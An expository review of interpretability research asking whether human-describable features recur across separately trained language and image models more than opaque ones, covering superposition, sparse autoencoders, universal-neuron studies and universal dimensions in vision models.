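# Do Interpretable Features Transfer Better Than Opaque Ones Across Tasks and Models?

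## Interpretable features, opaque features and what transfer means

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. Some patterns in these numbers affect the output, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, call them features. A feature is interpretable if people can describe it well enough to predict when it is active, for example when the text is in French or the picture contains a curve. It is opaque if nobody has found such a description. Whether interpretable features transfer better than opaque ones to other networks, other tasks and unfamiliar data is an empirical question, and there are decent arguments for expecting either answer.

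The argument that interpretable features transfer better is that a feature people can describe usually corresponds to something real in the data, so any network trained on similar data has a use for it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) remarks that the features people had found so far looked like basic abstractions for reasoning about the data, and that the same ones kept forming in different models. But whether people can describe a feature depends partly on their vocabulary, their eyesight and how long they have been looking. The paper gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. If AlphaFold relies on a chemical structure that chemists have not noticed, that feature is opaque today but may still be useful to every other network that predicts folding.

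An opaque feature can also become interpretable without any change in the network, once researchers work out what it responds to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a family of neurons in image networks that confused them at first. The neurons turned out to respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, which is a decent cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background.

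### Features, neurons and superposition

Two common definitions of "feature" settle part of the question in advance. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode, which excludes opaque features. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining it as a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which means every feature recurs across such networks. A neutral definition counts any property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations or as a single neuron, whether or not anyone can describe it.

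A neuron is one entry in a layer's list of activations. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of entries. If feature *i* has direction wᵢ and is active with strength fᵢ, the activation vector is roughly the sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, with most strengths at zero on any given input. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Rotating this vector and undoing the rotation in the weights that read it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and researchers have to look for features in the residual stream as directions.

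Neurons are a poor unit even where they have special status, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent concept. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

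The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains that when there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, so some features must share.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how features can share dimensions by placing three feature directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If one feature is active with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, and reading along each of the others gives −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes those false readings, so three features fit into two dimensions without error. This depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. If all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, which is also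 the result when no feature is active.

Networks do find such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

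A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two orthogonal features each start on their own neuron, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features remain orthogonal. Bricken and colleagues describe one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token (a word or piece of a word). The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two.

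This matters for transfer because an opaque neuron may be a mixture of features that are each describable. If the mixture differs from one training run to the next, the neuron will not recur, even though every feature in it does.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

The standard tool for undoing the jumble is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Given an activation vector h, it computes:

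- Encoder: z = ReLU(Uh + b)
- Decoder: ĥ = Dz + c
- Loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The SAE learns the matrices U and D and the offsets b and c. The vector z is the sparse code, with one entry per dictionary feature, and each column of D is the direction of the corresponding feature. The loss penalizes poor reconstruction. It also penalizes total activity in the code, weighted by λ, which pushes most entries to zero.

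Suppose the three directions in the plane from before, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), stand for French, computer code and legal language. Let the rows of U be the same directions, let every entry of b be −0.2, and set c = 0 and λ = 0.1. A French passage gives h = (2, 0). The encoder's raw readings are 2, −1 and −1. Adding b makes them 1.8, −1.2 and −1.2, and the ReLU leaves z = (1.8, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (1.8, 0), so the loss is 0.22, with 0.04 from the error and 0.18 from activity. If a passage instead has French and computer code both active with strength 1, then h = (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder gives z = (0.3, 0.3, 0). The correct two entries are active, but at 0.3 instead of 1, and the loss rises to 0.55.

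Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, and Anthropic later fitted a dictionary of 34 million entries to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, so it does not show how many features the model has. Each entry is a candidate feature and can be subtly wrong. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE feature for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word already encoded its first letter.

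Researchers who already know which property they want to find can train a probe instead of a dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts the property from the activations. Probes are often more sensitive than SAEs. In models trained on chess games, where the true board position is known, Shi and colleagues report that linear probes scored 0.98 on recovering board properties, while the best SAEs scored 0.48. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present, because two features that share one dimension can be almost fully readable with a ReLU but only half readable by any linear map.

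### How researchers measure interpretability

Papers often use the phrase "interpretable feature" without defining it. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, reviewed 106 machine-learning papers that used the phrase or an equivalent and found that only 30 gave a definition or metric. In their own field, models that take tables of data as input, they found that whether a feature is interpretable depends on the reader. An input labelled "role of child is sibling is FALSE" confused social workers screening child-welfare cases, although a person had chosen it and worded it in ordinary English.

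The oldest method for features inside a network is to collect the inputs that activate a feature most and ask a person what they have in common. This is unreliable on its own because people also find themes in the inputs that most activate a random direction. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets for the model's own coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of random sets of sentences.

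Bricken and colleagues sampled inputs evenly across each feature's whole range of activity, because many polysemantic neurons look interpretable at their highest activations but less so at lower ones. One author scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which samples came from features and which from neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that no hypothesis came to mind, while the median sample from an SAE feature scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Scores from one annotator are weak evidence, but the gap is large.

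Millions of features are too many for people to describe, so language models have to do it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the detection score to test these descriptions. An explainer model is given 40 short passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A second model, the judge, is given only that description and a mix of new passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. The score is the judge's accuracy. In the paper's tests, each feature had 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its activity range, and 100 non-activating ones, so random guessing would score about 0.5. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median score of 0.75 on a small Llama model.

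Detection scores are a useful but loose guide to human ratings. Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.59 between the two across 81 feature descriptions. Scores from different set-ups are also not comparable. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses 14 passages per feature, ten of them random, so for a rarely active feature, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also score well, so a good score does not establish that the network learned the feature during training.

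Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) argue in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that an interpretable feature should have a predictable effect on the output as well as a predictable trigger, whereas automatic labels are based only on triggers. Paulo and colleagues found features for which this matters, including one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model more likely to produce words about reputation. That effect is easy to describe, but the feature's detection score is only 0.6 because the contexts that activate it have no simple summary.

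### Three things people call opaque

A feature, whether a dictionary entry or a neuron, is most commonly called opaque when it scores low, meaning that its description predicts its activity poorly. The reputation feature is opaque in this sense. A feature may score low because it is a mixture, because it depends on more text than the 32-token passages the explainer saw, or because it makes sense only through its effects. It may also track a real regularity for which people have no concept. The transfer question is mostly about this last case, which is also the hardest to isolate.

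Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct, h − ĥ, dark matter. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which left up to 35% unexplained. Shi and colleagues cite work in which a linear regression on the activations predicted part of the leftover, so it is not all noise. Dark matter may even contain things people can understand. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which anyone can understand once it is plotted, but a circle is not a single direction and fits badly into a dictionary of directions.

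A feature can also be opaque because of the input it responds to. A network may rely on a pattern of pixels too faint for anyone to see, and the feature stays opaque even if the network represents that pattern along one clean direction. A better dictionary would not help, because the obstacle is human perception. Results on imperceptible pixel patterns are therefore weak evidence about low-scoring features in language models, and results on either do not apply to dark matter.

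### Four meanings of transfer

"Transfer" is just as overloaded. The studies use it for four different outcomes.

| Meaning | What changes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring | The model, trained separately | A feature in the new model is active on the same inputs |
| Being carried | The model, with a map fitted between the two | The feature's direction, sent through the map, detects or causes the same thing |
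| Being useful elsewhere | The task | A classifier built on the feature does well on labels it was not chosen for |
| Surviving distribution shift | The data, for the same task | A classifier fitted on the old data stays accurate on the new |

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) found groups of neurons that spanned the same small subspace in separately trained image networks, although the individual neurons differed. A neuron in such a group does not recur, because it has no single counterpart in the other network, but a linear map over several neurons could still reproduce it there. However, a flexible enough map can also construct a feature that the target model never had.

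A feature that recurs across models is not necessarily important to each model or useful for a given task. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which single neurons detected French text in language models of very different sizes. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Similarly, even if a feature for formal legal wording appeared in every language model, it could be a poor fraud detector once fraudsters changed their style.

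### The universality hypothesis and a fair comparison

The universality hypothesis, as Olah and colleagues state it, is that analogous features, and analogous connections between them, form across models and tasks. They found curve detectors and fine-versus-smooth texture detectors in several image architectures, but called this evidence anecdotal. Li and colleagues had already studied the question more systematically by comparing four networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks learned some features reliably, but other features appeared in one network and not another. A 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all models converge on the same basic units, from a weak version, in which convergence depends on the task, the data and the architecture. Ronge and colleagues cite this review and adopt the weak version.

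Neither version predicts that interpretable features recur *more* than opaque ones. Finding curve detectors everywhere cannot show this, because nobody searched in the same way for neurons that nobody could describe. A fair test needs a comparison group of opaque features that matches the interpretable group in everything except describability.

Both groups of features should come from the same model, and preferably from the same layer and dictionary. Paulo and colleagues found that features from larger dictionaries score higher on interpretability and those from the earliest layers score lower. Li and colleagues found that how well neurons match across networks varies by layer. If layers are pooled, depth alone could therefore create or hide a link between interpretability and recurrence.

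The groups also need to match on how often their features fire, because common features are easier to find twice. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 3,200 known directions and very uneven firing rates, in which SAEs recovered 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The study of language-specific concepts found that more specific features tend to get higher interpretability scores, so the score is also confounded with how broadly a feature responds.

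Finally, the interpretable and opaque groups need to match in their effect on the output, which researchers measure by removing a feature and seeing what changes. A feature's size in the activations can't replace this measurement, because a large feature may have little effect. In one case that Shi and colleagues review, 593 of an SAE's dictionary entries clustered around a single high-variance direction, yet scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. If the opaque group contains many entries like these, it will transfer badly for reasons unrelated to opacity.

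Even a well-matched comparison is limited by the imprecision of the detection score. The score's correlation with human judgement is only 0.59, so sorting features by it puts a fair number in the wrong group, which tends to shrink any real difference between the groups. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

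## Matching neurons and image dimensions across separately trained models

The simplest way to find which features recur is to run the same inputs through several separately trained models and look for units that respond alike. A unit can be a neuron or any other single number that a model computes for each input. For every pair of units from two models, researchers calculate the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A unit with a highly correlated partner in the other models counts as recurring, or universal. The researchers then check whether people can describe what the universal units respond to.

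In this design, the researchers find the recurring units before checking how interpretable those units are, so they have to examine the remaining units just as closely.

### Recurring neurons in five copies of GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the same architecture and training text but different random starting weights. They expected the neurons that recurred across copies to be mostly monosemantic. To find recurring neurons, they recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens of text and correlated each neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four.

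With tens of thousands of candidates, a neuron will often have a fairly good partner by luck. The researchers therefore subtracted a baseline, and they call the result the excess correlation of neuron *i*:

ϱᵢ = average over the other models *m* of [ maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄(i, j) ]

The first term is neuron *i*'s correlation with its best partner *j* in model *m*. The second is its best correlation after a random matrix mixes the neurons in each layer of model *m*, so that each new "neuron" is a random blend of the old ones. If a neuron's best correlations across the four other models average 0.8 with real neurons and 0.2 with random blends, its excess correlation is 0.6. A neuron scores about 0 if random blends match it as well as any real neuron does.

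In GPT2-medium, the larger GPT-2 design, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary, but the neurons above it recur quite consistently. On average, the correlation between one of these neurons and its best partner was only 0.105 higher in the most favourable of the four models than in the least favourable one.

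To work out what these neurons respond to, the researchers first inspected many by hand. They then wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit, and measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation each test explained. In the most common family, each neuron responds to one particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 English letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter on its own and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, for example if it contains a comma, or to the current token's position in the text. Some respond to grammatical features, such as negation and plurals, and others to topics, such as places in Canada or medical writing.

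These families show that many universal neurons are interpretable, but not that other neurons are less so, because the hand inspection and the taxonomy covered only universal neurons. In the study's statistical comparison, universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, whereas the activity of other neurons roughly follows a bell curve. One would expect rare, strong activity from a neuron that detects a single thing, even if people had no word for that thing.

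Even a universal neuron may respond to more features than it appears to. Gurnee and colleagues found that many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, which seems wasteful. One of their explanations is that the duplicates all respond to the same common feature, but each also responds to different rarer ones. The common feature would then dominate both the correlation between neurons and the description of each one.

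### Shared neurons in larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched neurons between different families of models, a harder case for recurrence than models that differ only in their random starting weights. The language models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. These families split text into tokens differently, so the researchers averaged each neuron's activity over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. They also matched neurons between models that recognize images and models that generate them.

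The researchers match two neurons if each is the other's most highly correlated partner. If neuron A correlates best with B, but B correlates better with a third neuron, they drop the pair. They call the matched neurons Rosetta neurons. The name and the rule come from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), an earlier paper by Dravid, Gandelsman, Efros and Shocher, which compared eight image models and typically found around 50 shared concepts per dataset. These included objects or their parts, such as a fish or a hand, and properties such as contour and shading.

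The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so it could produce many meaningless pairs. Two checks make this unlikely. Untrained networks yielded few matches, and the number of matches showed no trend with size. When the researchers shuffled one model's activity so that it no longer lined up with the other's on the same inputs, only 20 to 100 matches remained.

In trained models, the number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both language and image models. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones (10^0.6 ≈ 4), so its shared fraction is about 40% of the smaller model's. One family of image models, DINOv3, did not follow this pattern. Dravid and colleagues suspect that its training method is the reason, because it pushes the model's intermediate representations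 to match statistics from earlier in training.

Gurnee and colleagues had also found a smaller share in a larger model, but their numbers are harder to interpret. The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small and about 1.3% in GPT2-medium, which has about 2.7 times as many neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, the share would have fallen to two thirds of its GPT2-small value, but it fell to less than one third. Pythia-160M, which is about as large as GPT2-small, had a share of only 1.26%, so size can't fully explain the differences. The subtracted baseline may also contribute. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that if the best correlation with random blends rises faster with model size than the best correlation with real neurons, the excess correlation will fall even if universality hasn't.

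Like Gurnee and colleagues, Dravid and colleagues compared the selectivity of shared and unshared neurons, but they also tracked how the difference changed as models grew. In language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with every token in the vocabulary to measure how strongly its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. This concentration rose with model size among shared neurons and stayed near zero among the rest. For image models, they gave the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As models grew, GPT-5.4 answered yes for more of the shared neurons and fewer of the others.

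Judgements based on the most activating images tend to overrate interpretability in both groups, so the gap between the groups is better evidence than either figure alone. As a further check, GPT-5.4 was asked to pick out which of ten unseen images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. However, its instructions were to count a pattern as a single feature even if it was hard to name. The test therefore measures whether a neuron is monosemantic, and a monosemantic neuron can still be opaque.

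Dravid and colleagues compared two neurons from the same layer of a Pythia model, both of which a language model had labelled as responding to JavaScript. One had a match in an OPT model and the other did not. The researchers used each neuron to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. The matched neuron's selection scored 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The unmatched neuron's selection scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of a random selection, because that neuron also responded to PHP and other web code. This is only one pair of neurons, but it suggests that whether a neuron recurs in another model can indicate whether its description is accurate.

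### Why larger models share a smaller fraction of their neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a mathematical model in which features compete for neurons of their own. The derivation goes as follows.

1. A neuron's activity is a weighted sum of features, h = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + …, where the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The isolation of feature *r* is the variance that it contributes to its best neuron, divided by all the other variance there: sᵣ = Wᵣ² / (σ² + the sum of the other features' W²). The constant σ² is noise. If sᵣ = 3, feature *r* accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance.

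2. More isolation is better for the network, but with diminishing returns. The uncertainty about a feature is 1 before reading its neuron and 1/(1 + sᵣ) afterwards, which lowers the prediction loss by ½ log(1 + sᵣ) if the quantities follow bell curves. Some features matter more than others, so the *r*-th most important one gets the weight wᵣ = r^(−β), with β greater than 1.

3. The supply of isolation is limited. The total variance of the activations grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N, while the noise in each neuron stays the same. The isolation scores can therefore add up to at most κN, for some constant κ.

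4. The model assumes that training maximizes the total benefit, w₁ log(1 + s₁) + w₂ log(1 + s₂) + …, within this budget. At the maximum, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any, so wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ) is the same for all of them. Let r₀ be the rank at which isolation runs out. Then sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to r₀, and 0 for the rest.

5. Adding up these scores and setting the total equal to κN gives κN ≈ r₀^β/(β − 1) for large networks, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). A feature produces a detectable match if its isolation is at least some threshold τ, which holds up to rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β). The number of shared neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N.

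The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between 2 and about 1.4. If β = 2 and τ = 3, the exact budget equation is κN = (r₀ − 1)². A budget of 81 gives r₀ = 10, and the five most important features reach the threshold. With a hundred times as many neurons, the budget is 8,100, r₀ is 91 and 45 features reach the threshold, so the number of shared neurons grows only ninefold. The isolation of the fifth feature rises from 3 to about 330, so the neurons that were already shared become much cleaner.

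Isolation also determines how well neurons match across models. If a feature has isolation *s* in two models, and whatever else is mixed into its neuron in each model differs at random between the models, the two neurons have a correlation of s/(1 + s). The correlation is therefore 0.75 for an isolation of 3 and 0.2 for an isolation of 0.25.

This derivation makes no assumption about whether people can describe a feature. Important features get clean neurons, which are easier to describe and easier to match. An important feature that people had no concept for would also get a clean neuron and recur just as reliably. An easily described but unimportant feature would be mixed with other features and seem not to recur. If the model is right, interpretability and recurrence go together mainly because both depend on importance.

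The evidence for the model is fairly thin. Dravid and colleagues built synthetic networks with the predicted isolation scores, and their matching procedure recovered the predicted growth rates. This confirms that the derivation and the procedure are consistent with each other, but it does not show that real training divides up neurons in this way. The importance curve is also an assumption, and different values of β fit different pairs of model families.

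### Human labels for 8,100 image dimensions

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether recurring features are more interpretable, because people labelled both recurring and non-recurring units. The study covers 162 image models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, trained on a wide range of tasks and datasets. The researchers ran each model on 22,248 photographs from THINGS, an image database that cognitive scientists use, with 12 photographs for each of 1,854 object categories.

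Mahner and colleagues worked with similarities between photographs instead of matching neurons, which have no natural counterpart in a model of a different shape. For each pair of photographs, they took the distance *d* between the activations in a model's second-to-last layer and converted it to a similarity, exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the scale. The similarity is 1 if the model represents the two photographs identically, and it approaches 0 as *d* grows. The table of similarities is therefore the same size for every model, however many neurons the model has.

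They then approximated each table S as WWᵀ, where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, and its entries, called loadings, give the strength of that dimension in each photograph. The similarity of two photographs is calculated by multiplying their loadings on each dimension and adding the products. Suppose one dimension is for animals and another is for red things. A ladybird has loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, a grey cat has 0.9 and 0, and a fire engine has 0 and 0.9. The ladybird's similarity to the cat is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and its similarity to the fire engine is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The 162 models had 50 dimensions each, for a total of 8,100.

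To measure universality, the researchers paired the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with the 50 of another to maximize total agreement. Agreement between two dimensions is the squared cosine similarity of their loadings. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for the agreement that would remain if the photographs were shuffled. The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. For comparison, repeating the factorization on the same model gave a median agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimension fell well short of recurring perfectly.

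Crowd workers labelled 1,059 dimensions, which the researchers had chosen by clustering to represent the full set, as semantic (such as animals or food), visual (such as a colour or texture), both, or neither. They labelled 78% of the least universal dimensions "neither", compared with 4% of the most universal. "Semantic" and "both" together made up 80% of the most universal dimensions, which leaves about 16% for "visual". The visual share was roughly constant across the range of universality.

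These percentages give the chance that a universal dimension is interpretable, but the question here is whether an interpretable dimension is more likely to be universal. To estimate that roughly, suppose the least and most universal groups had 100 dimensions each, and exactly 16 in each were purely visual.

| Label | Least universal | Most universal | Share that are in the most universal group |
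|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78 | 4 | 5% |
| Visual | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Semantic or both | 6 | 80 | 93% |

On these assumptions, dimensions with any recognizable content recur much more often than those without. Among the recognizable dimensions, those for kinds of object recur much more often than purely visual ones, even though a dimension for the colour red is as easy to describe as one for animals.

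A second measure supports the labels without relying on raters. Mahner and colleagues calculated each dimension's category consistency, the fraction of the variation in its loadings that object category explains. Across all 8,100 dimensions, it had a rank correlation of 0.63 with universality. Object category explained about 78% of the variation in the most universal tenth of dimensions and about 29% in the least universal tenth. Category consistency measures object content rather than interpretability, so a dimension for a texture found in many kinds of object would score low even if it were easy to describe.

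The labels are noisy, with the median rater agreeing with the majority label 67% of the time. But random disagreement tends to shrink differences between groups, so it is unlikely to have produced a contrast as large as 78% against 4%.

The researchers also looked for a property of the models that explained universality, and mostly didn't find one. A model's average universality was unrelated to its accuracy (correlation −0.04) or number of parameters (0.08). Architecture and the amount of training data made no statistically significant difference. The training task mattered in one comparison of 25 networks with the same design and training images. Those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from images had the least universal. All 25 had much lower universality than the typical model in the full set, which Mahner and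 colleagues attribute to their narrow tasks.

This comparison is fairer than either of the neuron studies because the describable and indescribable dimensions come from the same layer of the same models and the same extraction procedure. Its main weakness is how it measures interpretability. A rater who picks "semantic" has seen some common theme, but nobody tested whether a written description of that theme would predict the loadings of new photographs.

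### Whether universal units matter more to the model

For the comparison to be fair, the two groups should also matter equally to the model. Mahner and colleagues measured a dimension's importance by removing it and seeing how much worse the remaining 49 explained the similarity table. Importance was almost unrelated to universality, with a median rank correlation of 0.08 within models and 0.01 across all dimensions together, so importance in this sense can't explain why the interpretable dimensions recur. But the measure only covers how a model arranges photographs in one layer, and a dimension could contribute a lot to that arrangement while having little effect on the model's output.

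Two other studies found that universal units do matter more. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) examined five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training, using the excess correlation and the 0.5 cutoff from Gurnee and colleagues. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at one point were still universal at the next. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero, about 94% of the neurons, had little effect. That result is surprising enough to call for a replication. The study also didn't compare universal neurons with others that fire equally often or have equally large weights.

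The other study is by Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, who report a strong correlation between a concept's universality and its importance. They trained a single SAE on three image models at once: DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one sparse code. At each training step, the SAE encodes a batch of activations from one randomly chosen model and uses the code to reconstruct the activations of all three:

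Loss = ‖A₁ − ZD₁‖ + ‖A₂ − ZD₂‖ + ‖A₃ − ZD₃‖

Here A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the three models' activations on the same images, Z is the shared code and D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the decoders. The shared concepts included colours, curves, animal haunches and the faces of crowds. Some did not appear when the researchers trained a separate SAE on each model.

The loss may produce some of the correlation with importance. A dictionary entry lowers the loss most if it helps to reconstruct all three models and accounts for a lot of the variation in each, so training favours entries that are both shared and large. Mahner and colleagues avoided this by decomposing each model separately and matching the dimensions afterwards, and they used 162 models instead of three. Their near-zero correlation is therefore the better evidence on image models, at least for importance to the similarity structure. The GPT-2 result is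 the main evidence on how dimensions affect a model's output, which matters more for the capacity model of Dravid and colleagues.

### Universal dimensions and the human brain

If universal features are the ones people can describe, they might also resemble the brain's representations. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this on more than 200,000 dimensions from three sets of image networks. The networks differed in their random starting weights in one set, in architecture in another and in training task in the third. The dimensions were principal components, perpendicular directions in a layer's activations ordered by how much of the variation they account for.

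Chen and Bonner defined a component's universality by how well a linear regression on another network's activations predicts it, and took the median over all the other networks. They defined brain similarity in the same way, but replaced the other networks with brain scans from eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs. Most components scored near zero on both measures, but those that scored high on one tended to score high on the other, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 in the three sets. Part of this correlation arises because components that account for more variation tend to be more universal. After the researchers controlled for a component's rank by variation accounted for, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

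The universal components also had more recognizable content. In a late layer of the networks that differed in training task, Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal components and measured how similar each pair of photographs was on them. These similarities had a correlation of 0.37 with the similarities in meaning between the photographs' human-written captions. For the 100 least universal components, the correlation was 0.00.

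Mahner and colleagues found a similar pattern in monkeys and in human behavior. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting both activity in a region of the macaque brain involved in recognizing objects (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted the odd one out 42% of the time and the less universal half 37%, where guessing would give 33%.

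Resembling a brain is only indirect evidence of interpretability, since people can't put into words most of what their visual system computes. Chen and Bonner also found some shared dimensions in untrained networks, so a feature can recur without any model having learned it. These dimensions were shared because natural images have regularities that show up even through random weights. In the late layer the researchers examined, they mostly tracked coarse differences in brightness and had almost no relation to the captions.

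Universality also depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner give the example of networks trained to count the red pixels in an image. They would all share a feature that is trivial to describe but has little in common with the features of ordinary image networks.

### Other explanations for the link

In these studies, the units that recur across models are cleaner and have more recognizable content than those that don't. This fits the view that models converge on interpretable features, but the choice of images, the decomposition method and the mixing of features could each produce a similar pattern.

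The first problem with Mahner and colleagues' result is the photographs. THINGS shows one object at a time, from categories with everyday names, so differences between named categories make up much of what there is to represent. A feature that varies little across these photographs barely affects the similarity table, even if it matters a great deal for other images. The researchers repeated the universality analysis with ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered scenes, and models ranked largely the same by universality (a rank correlation of 0.81). But that check tests which models have universal dimensions and provides little evidence about which dimensions people can describe. ObjectNet's photographs are also of nameable objects. Chen and Bonner's results help somewhat, because they used photographs of everyday scenes and their universal components also had semantic content, but captions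 tend to describe what people find easy to put into words.

The models have a similar bias. Many of them learned to sort photographs into categories that people chose, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their set leans towards models built for tasks that people find useful. Models trained for quite different purposes might converge on features that people find much harder to describe.

The decomposition is a more serious problem. Mahner and colleagues required the loadings to be non-negative partly because this tends to give readable dimensions, each grouping photographs that have something in common. A feature that doesn't fit this format may be split across several dimensions or lost, and the researchers note that the method can't recover features in superposition. The "neither" dimensions are therefore the leftovers from a method suited to readable features, which makes them a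 poor sample of the opaque features in the original networks.

Some of these leftover dimensions may not correspond to any feature in the network. If the factorization determines a dimension poorly, raters will see no pattern in it and it will also fail to match, even if the network has no opaque feature there. The median agreement of 0.84 between repeated runs suggests that most dimensions are reasonably stable. But the least universal dimensions, where this problem is most likely, could still be unstable despite the high median.

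For neurons, the main alternative explanation is that a single neuron can mix several features. Suppose a neuron in one model responds equally to French text and computer code, and its closest counterpart in another model responds equally to French text and legal language. If the three features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the two neurons correlate at only 0.5. People would probably call both neurons opaque, and a strict cutoff would count them as not recurring, even though all three features may be present in both models. The neuron results of Gurnee and colleagues and of Dravid and colleagues don't distinguish this case from one in which a single opaque feature fails to recur.

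Chen and Bonner's method is less affected by mixing, because a regression can combine many units of one network to reproduce a mixture in another. The least universal components they found still had no relation to the captions, and a one-to-one matching gave much the same pattern of universality as the regression. This suggests that mixing isn't the whole explanation, at least in image networks. However, components that account for very little variation may be mostly noise, which wouldn't be shared between networks or relate to the captions.

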